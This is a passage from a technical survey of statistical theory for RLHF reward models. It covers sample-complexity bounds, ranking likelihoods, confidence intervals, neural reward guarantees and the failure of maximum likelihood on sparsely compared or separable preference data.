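This form holds when the logarithm multiplying $d$ is at least one. The table compares the two bounds for the same 4,096 features and 50,000 comparisons, with $C=1$ in the first bound and $\delta=0.05$ in the second.

| $LB$ | Largest possible gap | $1/\gamma$ | Bound from $\sqrt{d/n}/\gamma$ | Bound with the square root of $1/\gamma$ |
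|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 4 | 57 | 16 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 22,000 | 6,300 | 108 |

Even the sharper bound is barely informative in the first row, and in the other two it exceeds the largest possible gap. These guarantees show how the error shrinks with more data (four times as many comparisons halve it), but they do not ensure that a reward model trained on a dataset of this size is accurate.

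The actual error is probably much smaller. If all pairs were evenly matched, the large-sample formula would give a root-mean-square gap error of $2\sqrt{d/n}=0.57$, which could still turn a true probability of 50 percent into an estimate of 64 percent. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 1.6 million comparisons by this formula. Guaranteeing an error of 0.1 with the first bound at $LB=1$ would take 37 million.

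The number of features may also overstate the difficulty. Zhu and colleagues remark that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie close to a surface of much lower dimension. The proof depends on $d$ through the number of independent directions in which the compared pairs differ. If they differ in only 400, then 400 replaces 4,096 and $\sqrt{d/n}$ falls to 0.09. The survey by Liu, Shi and Sun lists feature vectors from 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 in GPT-3. Based only on the number of features, the larger network has the weaker guarantee, but its features may still be the better choice because a linear function of them may come closer to the true reward.

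### Near-certain choices and the scale of rewards

The exponential factor in these bounds reflects how little information a comparison gives about the size of a reward gap when that gap is large. Estimating a gap of 10 takes about 5,500 times as many comparisons as estimating a gap of zero to the same precision.

This becomes a problem for choosing responses when people compare good responses only with bad ones. Suppose A and B are both good and C is poor, with A's reward 10 higher than C's and B's 9 higher. Annotators prefer A to C with probability 0.99995 and B to C with probability 0.99988, so nearly every label will favor the good response. If they compare A and B directly, they prefer A with probability 0.73. Estimating the gap between A and B from comparisons with C takes nearly 12,000 times as many comparisons as estimating it directly to the same precision.

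In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this difference to remove the exponential factor for online RLHF, in which the policy writes new responses during training and people compare them. Earlier guarantees required a number of comparisons that grew exponentially with $R_{\max}$, the largest possible gap, which corresponds to $2LB$ above.

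The SE-POPO algorithm runs in about $R_{\max}$ stages. Within each stage, one response in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from a fixed comparison policy. The training objective combines the usual log loss with a bonus for policies that would often beat the comparison policy, which encourages the algorithm to try responses it knows little about. The policy at the end of each stage becomes the comparison policy for the next.

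The proof relies on an inequality between rewards and win probabilities. Let $y^*$ be the best response to a prompt and $y'$ the response from the comparison policy. If the reward of $y$ exceeds that of $y'$ by at most 1, then

$$r(x,y^*)-r(x,y)\;\le\;20\,R_{\max}\big[P(y^*\succ y'\mid x)-P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big].$$

Once the comparison policy is no longer poor, a response that beats $y'$ almost as often as the best response does is almost as good as the best. Against a poor comparison policy, many mediocre responses win nearly every time, so win rates barely separate them from the best. But a policy that beats a poor one nearly every time must have a reward higher by at least a constant, so each replacement raises the comparison policy's reward by at least that much, and about $R_{\max}$ replacements are enough.

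Bringing regret below $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $d\,R_{\max}^7/\epsilon^2$ comparisons, apart from logarithmic factors and the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. At $R_{\max}=10$, the factor $R_{\max}^7$ is 10 million. The corresponding factor in the number of comparisons is about 485 million under the bound of Zhu and colleagues and 22,000 under the sharper one. The goals differ, so these figures are only a rough guide, but the polynomial rate may be better only at large reward scales.

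The result shows that SE-POPO can find a good policy without knowing the reward gaps between good and bad responses, but those gaps remain as hard to measure as before. SE-POPO also requires fresh comparisons throughout training, so it does not help with an existing dataset. The main theorem assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features of the two responses. This assumption generally conflicts with a linear reward passed through the logistic function, although the paper extends the result to other classes.

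In experiments with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, where another reward model supplied the labels, SE-POPO reached a win rate of 73.3 percent on held-out prompts, compared with 72.4 and 73.0 percent for two other online methods. A separate, more direct test of the effect of sampling compared a policy trained on pairs of its own responses with one trained on pairs that each included a response from the starting model. After three rounds, the first policy beat the starting model 91.2 percent of the time and the second 89.4 percent. The second policy's distribution of rewards hardly changed between the last two rounds, as one would expect if its responses already won most comparisons.

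### Rankings of several responses

Annotators sometimes rank $K$ responses to a prompt instead of choosing between two. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to this case. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best response, removes it, picks the best of the rest, and so on:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

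Maximum likelihood uses this probability for the whole ranking. For InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI instead split each ranking into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and minimized the ordinary log loss as if these were separate comparisons. The split version is not a true likelihood. If three responses are equally good, each of the six possible rankings has probability 1/6, but multiplying the probabilities of its three pairs gives 1/8. The six products sum to 3/4, and the remaining 1/4 is assigned to the two cyclic outcomes, which no ranking can produce.

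Splitting rankings into pairs still gives a consistent estimate. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the probability that one response ranks above another is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability, whatever else is in the list. Zhu and colleagues show that the expected log loss for each pair is therefore the entropy of the choice plus a Kullback-Leibler divergence that is zero when the estimated reward gap equals the true one. The argument also holds for nonlinear rewards.

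The full-ranking likelihood has the smaller variance in large samples, because splitting ignores the dependence between pairs from the same ranking. Zhu and colleagues give general formulas for both variances. When the responses are equally good, the formulas simplify to $(K-1)/(K-H_K)$ for the full ranking and $4(K+1)/(3K)$ for splitting, up to a common factor, where $H_K=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1K$. The table shows the extra variance from splitting and how far the true standard error exceeds the one a standard logistic regression program would report for the split pairs.

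| Responses per ranking | Pairs per ranking | Extra variance from splitting | True standard error relative to the reported one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4% | 1.15 |
| 4 | 6 | 6% | 1.29 |
| 9 | 36 | 14% | 1.83 |

Splitting a ranking into pairs loses a modest amount of precision, but treating those pairs as independent greatly understates the estimate's uncertainty, because 36 pairs from one ranking contain much less information than 36 independent comparisons.

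In simulations with three features and up to 500 rankings, Zhu and colleagues found that the full likelihood gave smaller errors than splitting rankings into pairs, and that the difference was larger with nine responses than with four. Their finite-sample bounds suggest the opposite, since the bound for the full likelihood grows with $K^2$ and the bound for splitting does not, but they attribute this to a loose proof. Splitting also remains consistent if every pair follows Bradley-Terry, even when whole rankings do not follow Plackett-Luce. The full-likelihood estimate may be inconsistent in that case.

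### Confidence intervals for rewards

For a linear reward, the large-sample theory of logistic regression gives an interval for any reward gap. If $z$ is the feature difference between two responses, the 95 percent interval is

$$\hat\eta^\top z\;\pm\;1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{z^\top F^{-1}z}{n}},\qquad F=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\,z_iz_i^\top.$$

The interval widens when few comparisons provide information about the direction of $z$, or when the outcomes of those comparisons were nearly certain. It relies on the assumption that all annotators are equally reliable.

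Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, drop that assumption. In their model the probability of a choice is $\sigma(c(u)\cdot\text{gap})$, where $u$ describes the annotator and $c(u)$ is the annotator's reliability. Reliability works like the rationality coefficient $\beta$ but varies between people, and is negative for someone who tends to pick the worse response. Both the reward and the reliability are linear in known features. One term in $c(u)$ has a fixed coefficient, which sets the unit of reward.

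The log loss is convex in the reward weights when the reliability weights stay fixed, and the other way round, but it is not convex in both together. The algorithm therefore alternates between gradient steps on the two sets of weights. The researchers prove that it converges if it starts close enough to the truth and the two sets interact only weakly, and that with enough steps its estimates have the same large-sample distribution as the MLE. The information about the reward weights becomes

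$$\tilde F=F_{\eta\eta}-F_{\eta c}\,F_{cc}^{-1}\,F_{c\eta},$$

where $F_{\eta\eta}$ is the information that would be available if reliability were known, and the second term is the part lost to estimating it. The intervals use $\tilde F$ in place of $F$, so they are generally wider than they would be with known reliabilities.

In simulations with three reward features, nominal 95 percent intervals for individual rewards contained the true value in 92 to 94 percent of trials with 200 comparisons and in about 95 percent with 600. The researchers then applied the method to PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored answers from various language models. They converted the scores into 42,306 comparisons, trained on 80 percent of them, and took 2,048 features from OPT-1.3B, a small pretrained model that they left unchanged.

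Two examples show how wide the resulting intervals are. For two film reviews with estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, the interval for the gap runs from −1.14 to 1.18, so an annotator with a reliability of one might prefer the first review between 24 and 77 percent of the time. For two cocktail recipes with estimated rewards of 1.445 and −0.101, the interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71. The first recipe is therefore better at the 95 percent level, but its win probability could be anywhere from 59 to 94 percent. The rate predicts intervals of roughly this width. With 2,048 features and some 34,000 training comparisons between evenly matched responses, the simple formula gives a typical interval of plus or minus 0.96.

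The researchers also compared two chatbots on 805 prompts and counted a tie whenever the interval contained zero. One chatbot's win rate was 50.4 percent, so it won on only six more prompts than it lost.

The exact interval widths are open to doubt. For the gap between two rewards, Liu, Lu and Sun add the variances of the rewards, arguing that the answers are independent because they come from different models. But both rewards depend on the same estimated weights, so their errors are correlated even if the answers are independent. The variance of the gap depends on the difference between the feature vectors, as in the formula for equally reliable annotators, so adding the variances makes the interval too wide when the two answers have similar features.

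Other aspects of the application make the intervals too narrow. The theory assumes independent comparisons, but the average PRISM participant supplied about 28, and several often came from scores for the same prompt. The theory also treats the number of features as fixed while the data grow. The simulations had at least 200 comparisons for five unknown weights, or at least 40 per weight, while the PRISM model has fewer than 17 comparisons per reward weight. The researchers did not test whether the intervals contain the true reward 95 percent of the time under those conditions.

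## Neural reward functions: what has been proved

The linear theory relies on fixed features and a convex log loss. With a neural network, the loss is no longer convex in the parameters, and very different parameter settings can produce the same rewards. Theorems about neural reward models therefore bound the error in the fitted function rather than in its parameters. The tightness of the bound depends mainly on how many different functions the network can represent.

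### Counting candidate functions

Suppose a developer chooses the reward model from a list of $M$ candidate functions, one of which has exactly the true reward gaps. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove a bound for this case that holds whatever form the candidates take. For comparison $i$, let $p_i^*$ be the true probability that the first response wins, and $\hat p_i$ the probability that the MLE predicts. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

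$$\sum_{i=1}^n(\hat p_i-p_i^*)^2\;\le\;2\log\frac{M}{\delta}.$$

The proof compares how probable a candidate makes the recorded choices with how probable the truth makes them. Let $\Lambda$ be the ratio of the two for a candidate with predictions $p_i$. Each comparison contributes one factor to $\Lambda$, and the expected square root of that factor is

$$\sqrt{p_i\,p_i^*}+\sqrt{(1-p_i)(1-p_i^*)}\;\le\;1-\tfrac12(p_i-p_i^*)^2\;\le\;e^{-(p_i-p_i^*)^2/2}.$$

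The labels are independent, so the expected value of $\sqrt\Lambda$ is at most $\exp(-\tfrac12\sum_i(p_i-p_i^*)^2)$. By Markov's inequality, $\sqrt\Lambda$ exceeds $M/\delta$ times this bound with probability at most $\delta/M$ for each candidate, and so with probability at most $\delta$ for any of the $M$ candidates. The recorded choices are at least as probable under the MLE as under the truth, so the MLE's $\Lambda$ is at least 1. Therefore, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the MLE's sum of squared errors is at most $2\log(M/\delta)$. Wu and colleagues omit the factor 2 because their proof drops the square root at one step.

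Dividing this bound by the square of the smallest slope of $\sigma$ gives a bound on the errors in reward gaps. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the slope is at least 0.197, and the sum of squared gap errors is at most $52\log(M/\delta)$. With a million candidates, 50,000 comparisons and $\delta=0.05$, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.026 for probabilities and 0.13 for gaps. Increasing the number of candidates to a trillion raises these bounds only to 0.035 and 0.18.

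A network has infinitely many parameter settings, but many of them give almost the same rewards. The covering number of a class is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class lies within a small distance of one of them. The proof can then use these finitely many functions in place of the whole class, which adds a small error. The logarithm of the covering number is roughly the number of parameters times a logarithmic factor, so for a linear reward the argument recovers the rate of the previous section, up to that factor.

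Since computers store parameters with limited precision, we can also count functions directly. A network with $P$ parameters of 16 bits each can represent at most $2^{16P}$ functions, so $\log M$ is about $11P$, and the bound on the average squared error in probabilities is about $22P/n$. That error can never exceed 1, so the bound is informative only with more than 22 comparisons per parameter. For a model with seven billion parameters, that means about 155 billion comparisons. If we train only a million parameters and freeze the rest, it still means about 22 million comparisons.

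The penalty in the third step of RLHF makes the policy less sensitive to errors in the reward. Wu and colleagues study the policy that maximizes the estimated reward minus $\tau$ times the divergence from the reference model. They show that its true penalized reward falls short of the best possible by at most $1/\tau$ times an average squared error in the rewards. The objective is flat at its maximum, so a small error in the reward changes the policy slightly and lowers the objective by much less than the size of the error. Halving the shortfall therefore takes twice as many comparisons, whereas halving the unpenalized regret of a linear reward takes four times as many.

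The constant in this guarantee is very large. For rewards between 0 and 1, the required number of comparisons contains the factor $(6/\tau)\,e^{2/\tau+1}$, which is 121 at $\tau=1$ and 79 billion at $\tau=0.1$. With a weak penalty, the best policy can produce some responses up to $e^{1/\tau}$ times as often as the reference model, and data from the reference model may contain few of those responses.

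### A network on fixed embeddings

Sun and colleagues analyse reward models that freeze the language model and train only a small network on top of it, which greatly reduces the number of candidate functions. The frozen model turns each prompt-response pair into an embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and a multilayer network turns the embedding into a reward. They assume that the true reward is a function of the same embedding with smoothness $s$, which for $s=2$ means roughly that its slope changes at a limited rate.

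For a model fitted by log loss, the natural measure of error is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) risk, the model's expected log loss minus that of the true probabilities. This risk has no upper limit. Suppose the weaker response in a pair wins with probability 0.05, and the network scores the stronger one higher. The KL risk is 2.3 if the gap is 50 points and 24.8 if it is 500, although the predicted probability is wrong by only 0.05 in both cases. A few such pairs can dominate the average or make it infinite.

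Sun and colleagues therefore bound the truncated KL risk, which caps each logarithm at a constant $b$ of at least 2:

$$R_b=\mathbb E\Big[p^*\min\Big(b,\log\frac{p^*}{\hat p}\Big)+(1-p^*)\min\Big(b,\log\frac{1-p^*}{1-\hat p}\Big)\Big].$$

With $b=2$, the pair in the example has a risk of 0.05 whether the gap is 50 or 500. The mean squared error in the predicted probabilities is still at most a constant times the capped risk $R_b$.

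For a network with $D$ layers and a large enough $n$, the theorem gives

$$R_b\;\le\;C\,b\,D\,(\log n)^2\;n^{-\frac{(1+a)s}{(1+a)s+d}}.$$

The number $a$, between 0 and 1, describes how rare near-certain comparisons are. The share of pairs in which either response has a true win probability below $t$ must be at most a constant times $t^a$. If rewards are bounded, no win probability comes arbitrarily close to zero and $a=1$ is allowed. The theorem also limits the size and number of the network's nonzero weights and requires enough layers. The trained network's log loss may exceed the lowest possible value by at most the order of the bound.

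With $s=2$, $d=10$ and $a=1$, the exponent is $2/7$, so halving the bound takes about 11 times as many comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. With $a=0$, it takes 64 times as many. With $d=4{,}096$ and $a=1$, the bound's power-of-$n$ factor falls only from 1 to 0.99 as the number of comparisons $n$ grows from one to 50,000.

The rate depends on $d$ rather than $2d$ because the same network scores each response separately. A network that took both embeddings together and predicted the winner would have $2d$ inputs and a slower rate, and it would not produce a score for a single response. The theorem also allows the two responses to answer different prompts.

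Its implications for reward gaps are weaker, because converting an error in probabilities into an error in gaps means dividing by $p(1-p)$, as with a fixed list of items. This factor is close to zero when the gap is large, so large gaps remain poorly determined. Sun and colleagues conclude that annotators should compare responses with fairly similar rewards.

### Approximation error and sampling error

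A small network may be unable to represent the true reward, and a large one can fit the noise in the labels. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, separate these two errors and follow them through to regret. Let $\hat\ell(r)$ be the log loss of a reward function on the data, $\ell(r)$ its expected value on new comparisons, and $\tilde r$ the function within the network's reach that has the lowest expected loss. Then

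$$\ell(\hat r)-\ell(r^*)\;\le\;2\sup_r\big|\ell(r)-\hat\ell(r)\big|\;+\;\big[\ell(\tilde r)-\ell(r^*)\big].$$

The supremum is the sampling error, the largest difference between the loss on the data and the expected loss over all functions the network can represent. It appears twice, once for $\hat r$ and once for $\tilde r$. Comparing the two functions' losses on the data adds no further term, since $\hat r$ has the lowest such loss by definition. The bracket is the approximation error, which would remain even with unlimited comparisons.

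Luo and colleagues fix the width of the network and let its depth increase with the amount of data. If the depth is proportional to a number $m$, the approximation error is of order $m^{-2s/d}$ and the sampling error is of order $m/\sqrt n$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Setting $m=n^{d/(2d+4s)}$ makes both errors of order $n^{-s/(d+2s)}$. The squared error in the rewards shrinks at the same rate.

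The last step needs coverage. The theorem assumes that every prompt has the same finite set of responses and that the comparison graph between them stays well connected as data accumulate. This setting resembles choosing among a few advertisements or treatments. Preference datasets for language models don't meet the connectivity condition because their comparison graphs are disconnected.

The constants are also far from practice. For $s=2$, $d=10$ and 16,384 comparisons, the theorem's network is about a million units wide and 48,000 layers deep. In simulations with the same dimension and number of comparisons, Luo and colleagues trained networks with 4 to 4,096 units per layer and 3 to 13 layers. They used two possible responses and a true reward that was a sine function of the prompt's coordinates, and they ran each configuration 50 times. As the networks grew, regret fell and then rose,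 with a wide range of sizes close to the best result. Two other reward functions gave the same pattern.

The simulations support the trade-off between the two errors, but they do not show how the errors balance in a fine-tuned language model, because the simulated networks were trained from scratch and a reward model starts with features learned in pretraining.

### When the best response wins clearly

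An estimated reward can be inaccurate and still pick the best response, provided the best response is far enough ahead. Luo and colleagues express this as a margin condition. For every alternative response, the share of prompts on which the best response beats it with probability at most $\tfrac12+t$ must be no more than

$$c\,t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)},\qquad 0<\alpha<1.$$

If the best response's win probability is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the share is $2t$, so the condition holds with $\alpha=\tfrac12$. The condition rules out near-ties as $\alpha$ approaches 1 and stops restricting anything as $\alpha$ approaches 0.

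To see how this affects regret, take two responses and split the prompts by whether the true gap between them exceeds some threshold $h$. On prompts with a smaller gap, a wrong choice costs at most $h$, and the margin condition makes such prompts rare. On the others, the model chooses wrongly only if its reward error exceeds $h$, which happens on a share of prompts no larger than the mean squared error divided by $h^2$. The best threshold balances the two losses and gives

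$$\text{regret}\;\le\;C\,(\text{mean squared reward error})^{\frac{1}{3-2\alpha}}\;\approx\;n^{-\frac{s}{(d+2s)(3-2\alpha)}}.$$

Without the condition, the exponent on the squared error is $1/3$.

This exponent of $1/3$ can be raised to $1/2$ without a margin condition. If the model scores $y$ above the best response $y^*$, the reward lost is at most the error on $y$ plus the error on $y^*$, so regret is at most $\sqrt2$ times the root-mean-square reward error. The margin condition therefore improves the exponent only when $\alpha$ exceeds $\tfrac12$. The table shows the factor by which the number of comparisons must grow to halve the regret bound when $s=2$, ignoring logarithms. All three columns use Luo and colleagues' rate for the squared error.

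| Input dimension | No margin, exponent 1/3 | No margin, exponent 1/2 | Strongest margin, $\alpha\to1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 million | 16,384 | 128 |
| 20 | 69 billion | 17 million | 4,096 |
| 50 | $2\times10^{24}$ | $2\times10^{16}$ | 134 million |
| 4,096 | $10^{1851}$ | $10^{1234}$ | $10^{617}$ |

The rate for the squared error is probably loose as well. For bounded rewards with $s=2$ and $d=10$, Luo and colleagues prove a rate of $n^{-1/7}$, while Sun and colleagues prove $n^{-2/7}$ for the squared error in probabilities. The difference comes from the proofs. The gap between sample loss and expected loss shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, while the squared error in the proof for $M$ candidates shrinks as $1/n$. If the faster rate carries over to Luo and colleagues' setting, halving regret would take 128 times the data with no margin condition. The figure of 2.1 million therefore comes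 from one proof, and actual reward models may need far less data.

Whether the margin condition holds for a language model depends on what the model is choosing between. If it picks among a few sampled solutions to an arithmetic problem, one of them may be clearly best. If it can write any text, the best answer has paraphrases that are almost equally good, so near-ties are very common. Mistaking one paraphrase for another barely reduces the reward, but the pair still counts as a near-tie under the condition.

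Luo and colleagues suggest that developers may need to filter out ambiguous comparisons. The theorem gives little support for this, because removing near-ties from the training data does not change which of the policy's prompts have nearly tied responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, filtering would also discard the most informative comparisons.

In a second simulation, the researchers replaced the true choice probabilities of 10 to 80 percent of the training comparisons with random values between 0.4 and 0.6. Regret rose with the share replaced and varied more between runs. This procedure makes labels nearly random even for pairs with a large reward gap, so the result shows that uninformative labels increase regret, but not that comparing responses with similar rewards does.

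### Whether low intrinsic dimension helps

Zhu and colleagues suggest that embeddings lie close to a surface with far fewer than $d$ dimensions. If they do, and the reward varies smoothly along that surface, the surface's dimension might replace $d$ in the exponent. Luo and colleagues cite work of this kind on ordinary regression, but their own theorem uses the full input dimension.

Even if the replacement were proved, the dimension would have to be very low for the guarantee to be useful. In the linear case, having 400 independent directions instead of 4,096 made the guarantee much more useful. For a general function with smoothness 2 on a 400-dimensional surface, halving regret under the strongest margin would still multiply the data needed by $2^{202}$. At 20 dimensions the factor is 4,096, so 50,000 comparisons would become about 205 million. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues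 measure the intrinsic dimension of a reward model's embeddings.

Greater smoothness could also reduce the number of comparisons needed, because the exponent depends on the ratio of dimension to smoothness. As $s$ grows with $d$ fixed, the factor by which the number of comparisons must increase to halve regret under the strongest margin falls towards 4, the same as for a linear reward. Pretraining may well produce embeddings in which human preferences are close to linear, which would explain why small networks on frozen embeddings work at all. The theorems do not show that this happens, because they assume the smoothness. Their constants also grow quickly with smoothness. Luo and colleagues' bound contains the factor $d^{\lfloor s\rfloor+1}$, which is already 69 billion for $d=4{,}096$ and $s=2$.

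### Classification instead of Bradley-Terry

To choose the best of several responses, a reward model only needs to rank them correctly. Sun and colleagues call this property order consistency. An order-consistent reward is an increasing function of the true reward, so it picks the same response as the true reward even if the differences between its scores are wrong. Reinforcement learning also uses the sizes of those differences, so a correct order is not enough for it.

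Sun and colleagues propose a simpler way to learn the order of responses. They split each comparison into two examples, the winning response and the losing one, and train a classifier to predict whether a response won from its embedding alone. The log-odds of winning serve as the reward. Any classifier works, including decision trees, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss requires a model that scores both responses and subtracts one score from the other.

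If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, a response's probability of winning is the average of $\sigma(r-r')$ over its opponents' rewards $r'$. This average increases with $r$, so the classifier learns the right order as long as all responses face the same pool of opponents, but it can distort the gaps between rewards. For example, if the opponents' rewards are −2, 0 and 2 with equal probability, a response with reward 2 wins 79 percent of the time and one with reward 0 wins 50 percent. The difference in their log-odds is 1.3, while the true reward gap is 2.

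When annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, each response is scored relative to other responses to that prompt. A mediocre answer to a question that the language model usually gets wrong can therefore score higher than a good answer to an easy question. This is not a problem when choosing among answers to one prompt.

The formal guarantee for order consistency is weak. It applies only if the model agrees with the noisy labels more than 85 percent of the time, and even at 99 percent agreement it guarantees the correct order on at most 60 percent of pairs. Counting errors gives a stronger bound. A model that misranks a pair either disagrees with the label or agrees with a wrong one, so its error rate is at most the disagreement rate plus the label error rate. With 99 percent agreement and 3 percent wrong labels, the model orders at least 96 percent of pairs correctly.

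The experiments by Sun and colleagues are more informative. They trained reward models in more than 12,000 runs, using responses that six language models of two to eight billion parameters gave to prompts from the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF. Existing reward models supplied the preference labels, with error rates from 5 to 38 percent. The trained models took frozen embeddings from Gemma 2B, a small language model, as input. To evaluate each trained model, the researchers used it to pick the best of 500 responses to every test prompt, then scored that response with the reward model that had supplied the labels.

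| Condition | Better method |
|---|---|
| Overall, across base models and datasets | Classification |
| Fewer than 10 percent wrong labels | Bradley-Terry |
| More than 10 percent wrong labels | Classification |
| 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons at the default noise level | Classification |

The simulated labels followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, up to the scale of the reward, and maximum likelihood is the most efficient method for such data in large samples when the reward class is correct. The advantage under noise must therefore come from finite samples, training or the limits of the network. Sun and colleagues used one untuned configuration for each type of model. The Bradley-Terry networks may have fitted the incorrect labels more closely, in which case stronger regularization could narrow the difference.

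The same experiments tested comparisons between responses to different prompts. Two responses to the same prompt are often about equally good, and annotators then frequently choose the worse one. If rewards within a prompt are normally distributed, 67 percent of labels are correct when the variance is 1 and 78 percent when it is 4. Sun and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, labels are correct at least as often when the paired responses come from different prompts as when they come from the same one.

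In the experiments, comparing responses to different prompts gave better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt, especially when the two responses to each prompt were similar in quality. The advantage shrank when those two were the best and worst of ten responses. Random pairs of responses to the same prompt had reward gaps almost as small as pairs chosen for their similarity, so cross-prompt comparisons might also help with ordinary datasets. But the simulated annotator could compare any two responses by subtracting their scores, while a person may find it much harder to compare responses to different prompts, such as a good recipe and a good proof.

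### From the theorems to fine-tuned language models

Sun and colleagues' theorem assumes that the embedding is known in advance, so it does not cover a language model trained as a whole. The bound for a finite class covers this case in principle, but only with more than 22 comparisons per trained parameter. Freezing the embeddings makes the theorem applicable, but requires assuming that the reward is a smooth function of features the language model learned before training on any comparisons.

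The theorems also assume that training comes close to the lowest possible log loss within the class. Because the loss is nonconvex, developers have no practical way to check how close they are to that minimum. They may not want to reach it with a very large network, which can memorize the labels and drive the loss towards zero. They typically stop after one pass over the data, so the theorems do not describe the reward model they use.

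All three analyses assume that the choice model is correct. Luo and colleagues allow several models, including ones with ties and the Thurstone model, which replaces the logistic curve with a normal one, but the developer must still know which is right. Their approximation error accounts for a network that cannot represent the true reward, but not for people whose choices no single reward can explain, such as those with cyclic preferences. The simulations mostly do not test this problem, because the researchers generated nearly all labels from the model they then fitted.

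Comparisons that share an annotator or a prompt, like many of those in PRISM, are not independent. The proof for a finite class still holds if developers choose new pairs based on earlier labels, because the expected square root of each new factor stays below the same limit whatever came before. Wu and colleagues also analyse a policy that collects comparisons while it learns. But if an annotator's personal taste affects all their labels, their earlier choices help to predict later ones even when the true rewards are known. This limit can then fail, and 50,000 comparisons from a few dozen annotators may contain much less information than the bounds assume.

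## Rarely compared responses: infinite estimates, wrong winners and regularization

Most of the guarantees above assume that rewards stay within a known limit. The log loss sets no limit, so ordinary training can give an extreme score to a response that appears in only one or two comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) illustrate this in *Iterative Data Smoothing* with three responses to one prompt, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare responses 1 and 2 a thousand times, but responses 1 and 3 only once.

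The thousand comparisons estimate the gap between responses 1 and 2 with a standard error of 0.07, but the estimated gap between responses 1 and 3 depends on a single label. Response 3 wins that comparison with probability $1-\sigma(1)=0.27$. It is then unbeaten, so the MLE puts it infinitely far above response 1, and a policy that returns the highest-scoring response loses one unit of reward. If response 1 wins instead, the policy chooses correctly, but the estimated gap is still infinite.

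In both cases the expected log loss on new comparisons is infinite, because the model gives probability zero to an outcome that sometimes occurs. But this problem is slow to appear in the average loss. If training stops when response 3 leads by 50, the error adds less than 0.04 to the average loss on new comparisons with the same mix of pairs. A developer who watches only this average could easily miss that the model ranks the wrong response first.

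The problem gets worse as the number of rarely compared responses grows. If ten responses with reward 0 each meet response 1 once, at least one of them wins with probability 0.96. Even much worse responses are likely to produce a winner if there are enough of them. If a hundred responses each have a reward 3 below the best response's and are each compared with it once, at least one of them wins with probability 0.99.

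### Why the MLE can be consistent and still fail

The classical consistency theorem, which Zhu and colleagues restate for this setting, assumes that each pair's share of the comparisons stays fixed as the total grows. If one comparison in 1,001 involves response 3, about a thousand in a million do, and the standard error of its gap also falls to about 0.07.

In their counterexample, the share of comparisons involving response 3 shrinks as the dataset grows. Each of the $n$ comparisons involves response 3 with probability $1/n$, so the expected number of such comparisons is always one. For large $n$, the actual number approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean one, which gives four possible outcomes.

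| Comparisons between responses 1 and 3 | Probability | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | undetermined |
| Response 1 wins all of them | 40% | infinite, right order |
| Response 3 wins all of them | 11% | infinite, wrong order |
| Each wins at least once | 12% | finite |

The proof uses only the case of exactly one comparison with the wrong winner. It shows that for any $n$ above 500, with probability at least 0.09, the expected loss exceeds every bound and the policy picks the wrong response.

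Preference datasets for language models are closer to the counterexample than to the setting of the theorem. Developers who pay for more comparisons usually add new prompts and responses, so the number of comparisons per response stays close to one.

### Separable data

Estimates can be infinite even when responses share features. Let $z_i$ be the features of the preferred response in comparison $i$ minus those of the rejected one. A linear reward has no finite MLE if some weight vector $u$ satisfies $u^\top z_i\ge 0$ for every comparison, with strict inequality for at least one, because the loss keeps falling as larger multiples of $u$ are added to the weights. When every response has its own score, this condition reduces to a failure of Zermelo and Ford's condition. When all the inequalities are strict, the data are separable, and scaling up $u$ drives the loss to zero.

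A rare feature is enough to make an estimate infinite. Suppose only one response in the dataset is written in verse, and it wins its comparison. Raising the weight on verse improves the fit to that comparison and affects no other, so the weight grows without limit and the model scores any response in verse above any in prose.

Data are always separable when there are no more comparisons than features and the vectors $z_i$ are linearly independent, because we can then find weights that give every comparison a gap of 1, whatever the labels. With purely random labels, a counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 puts the changeover at two comparisons per feature. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, found the exact threshold for labels that contain information, assuming that the features follow a normal distribution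 and that their number $d$ grows in proportion to $n$. For a Bradley-Terry fit, which has no intercept, a finite estimate almost surely fails to exist in the limit if

$$\frac dn\;>\;h(\omega)=\min_{t}\;\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\;tV-Z)^2\big].$$

Here $\omega$ is the standard deviation of the true reward gaps and $Z$ is a standard normal variable. $V$ is the true reward gap between the preferred and the rejected response, divided by $\omega$. Below the threshold, a finite estimate exists with probability approaching one. The table lists values of the formula.

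| Standard deviation of true gaps | Comparisons needed per feature | Comparisons needed for 4,096 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 8,200 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 9,300 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 11,900 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 15,000 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 22,100 |

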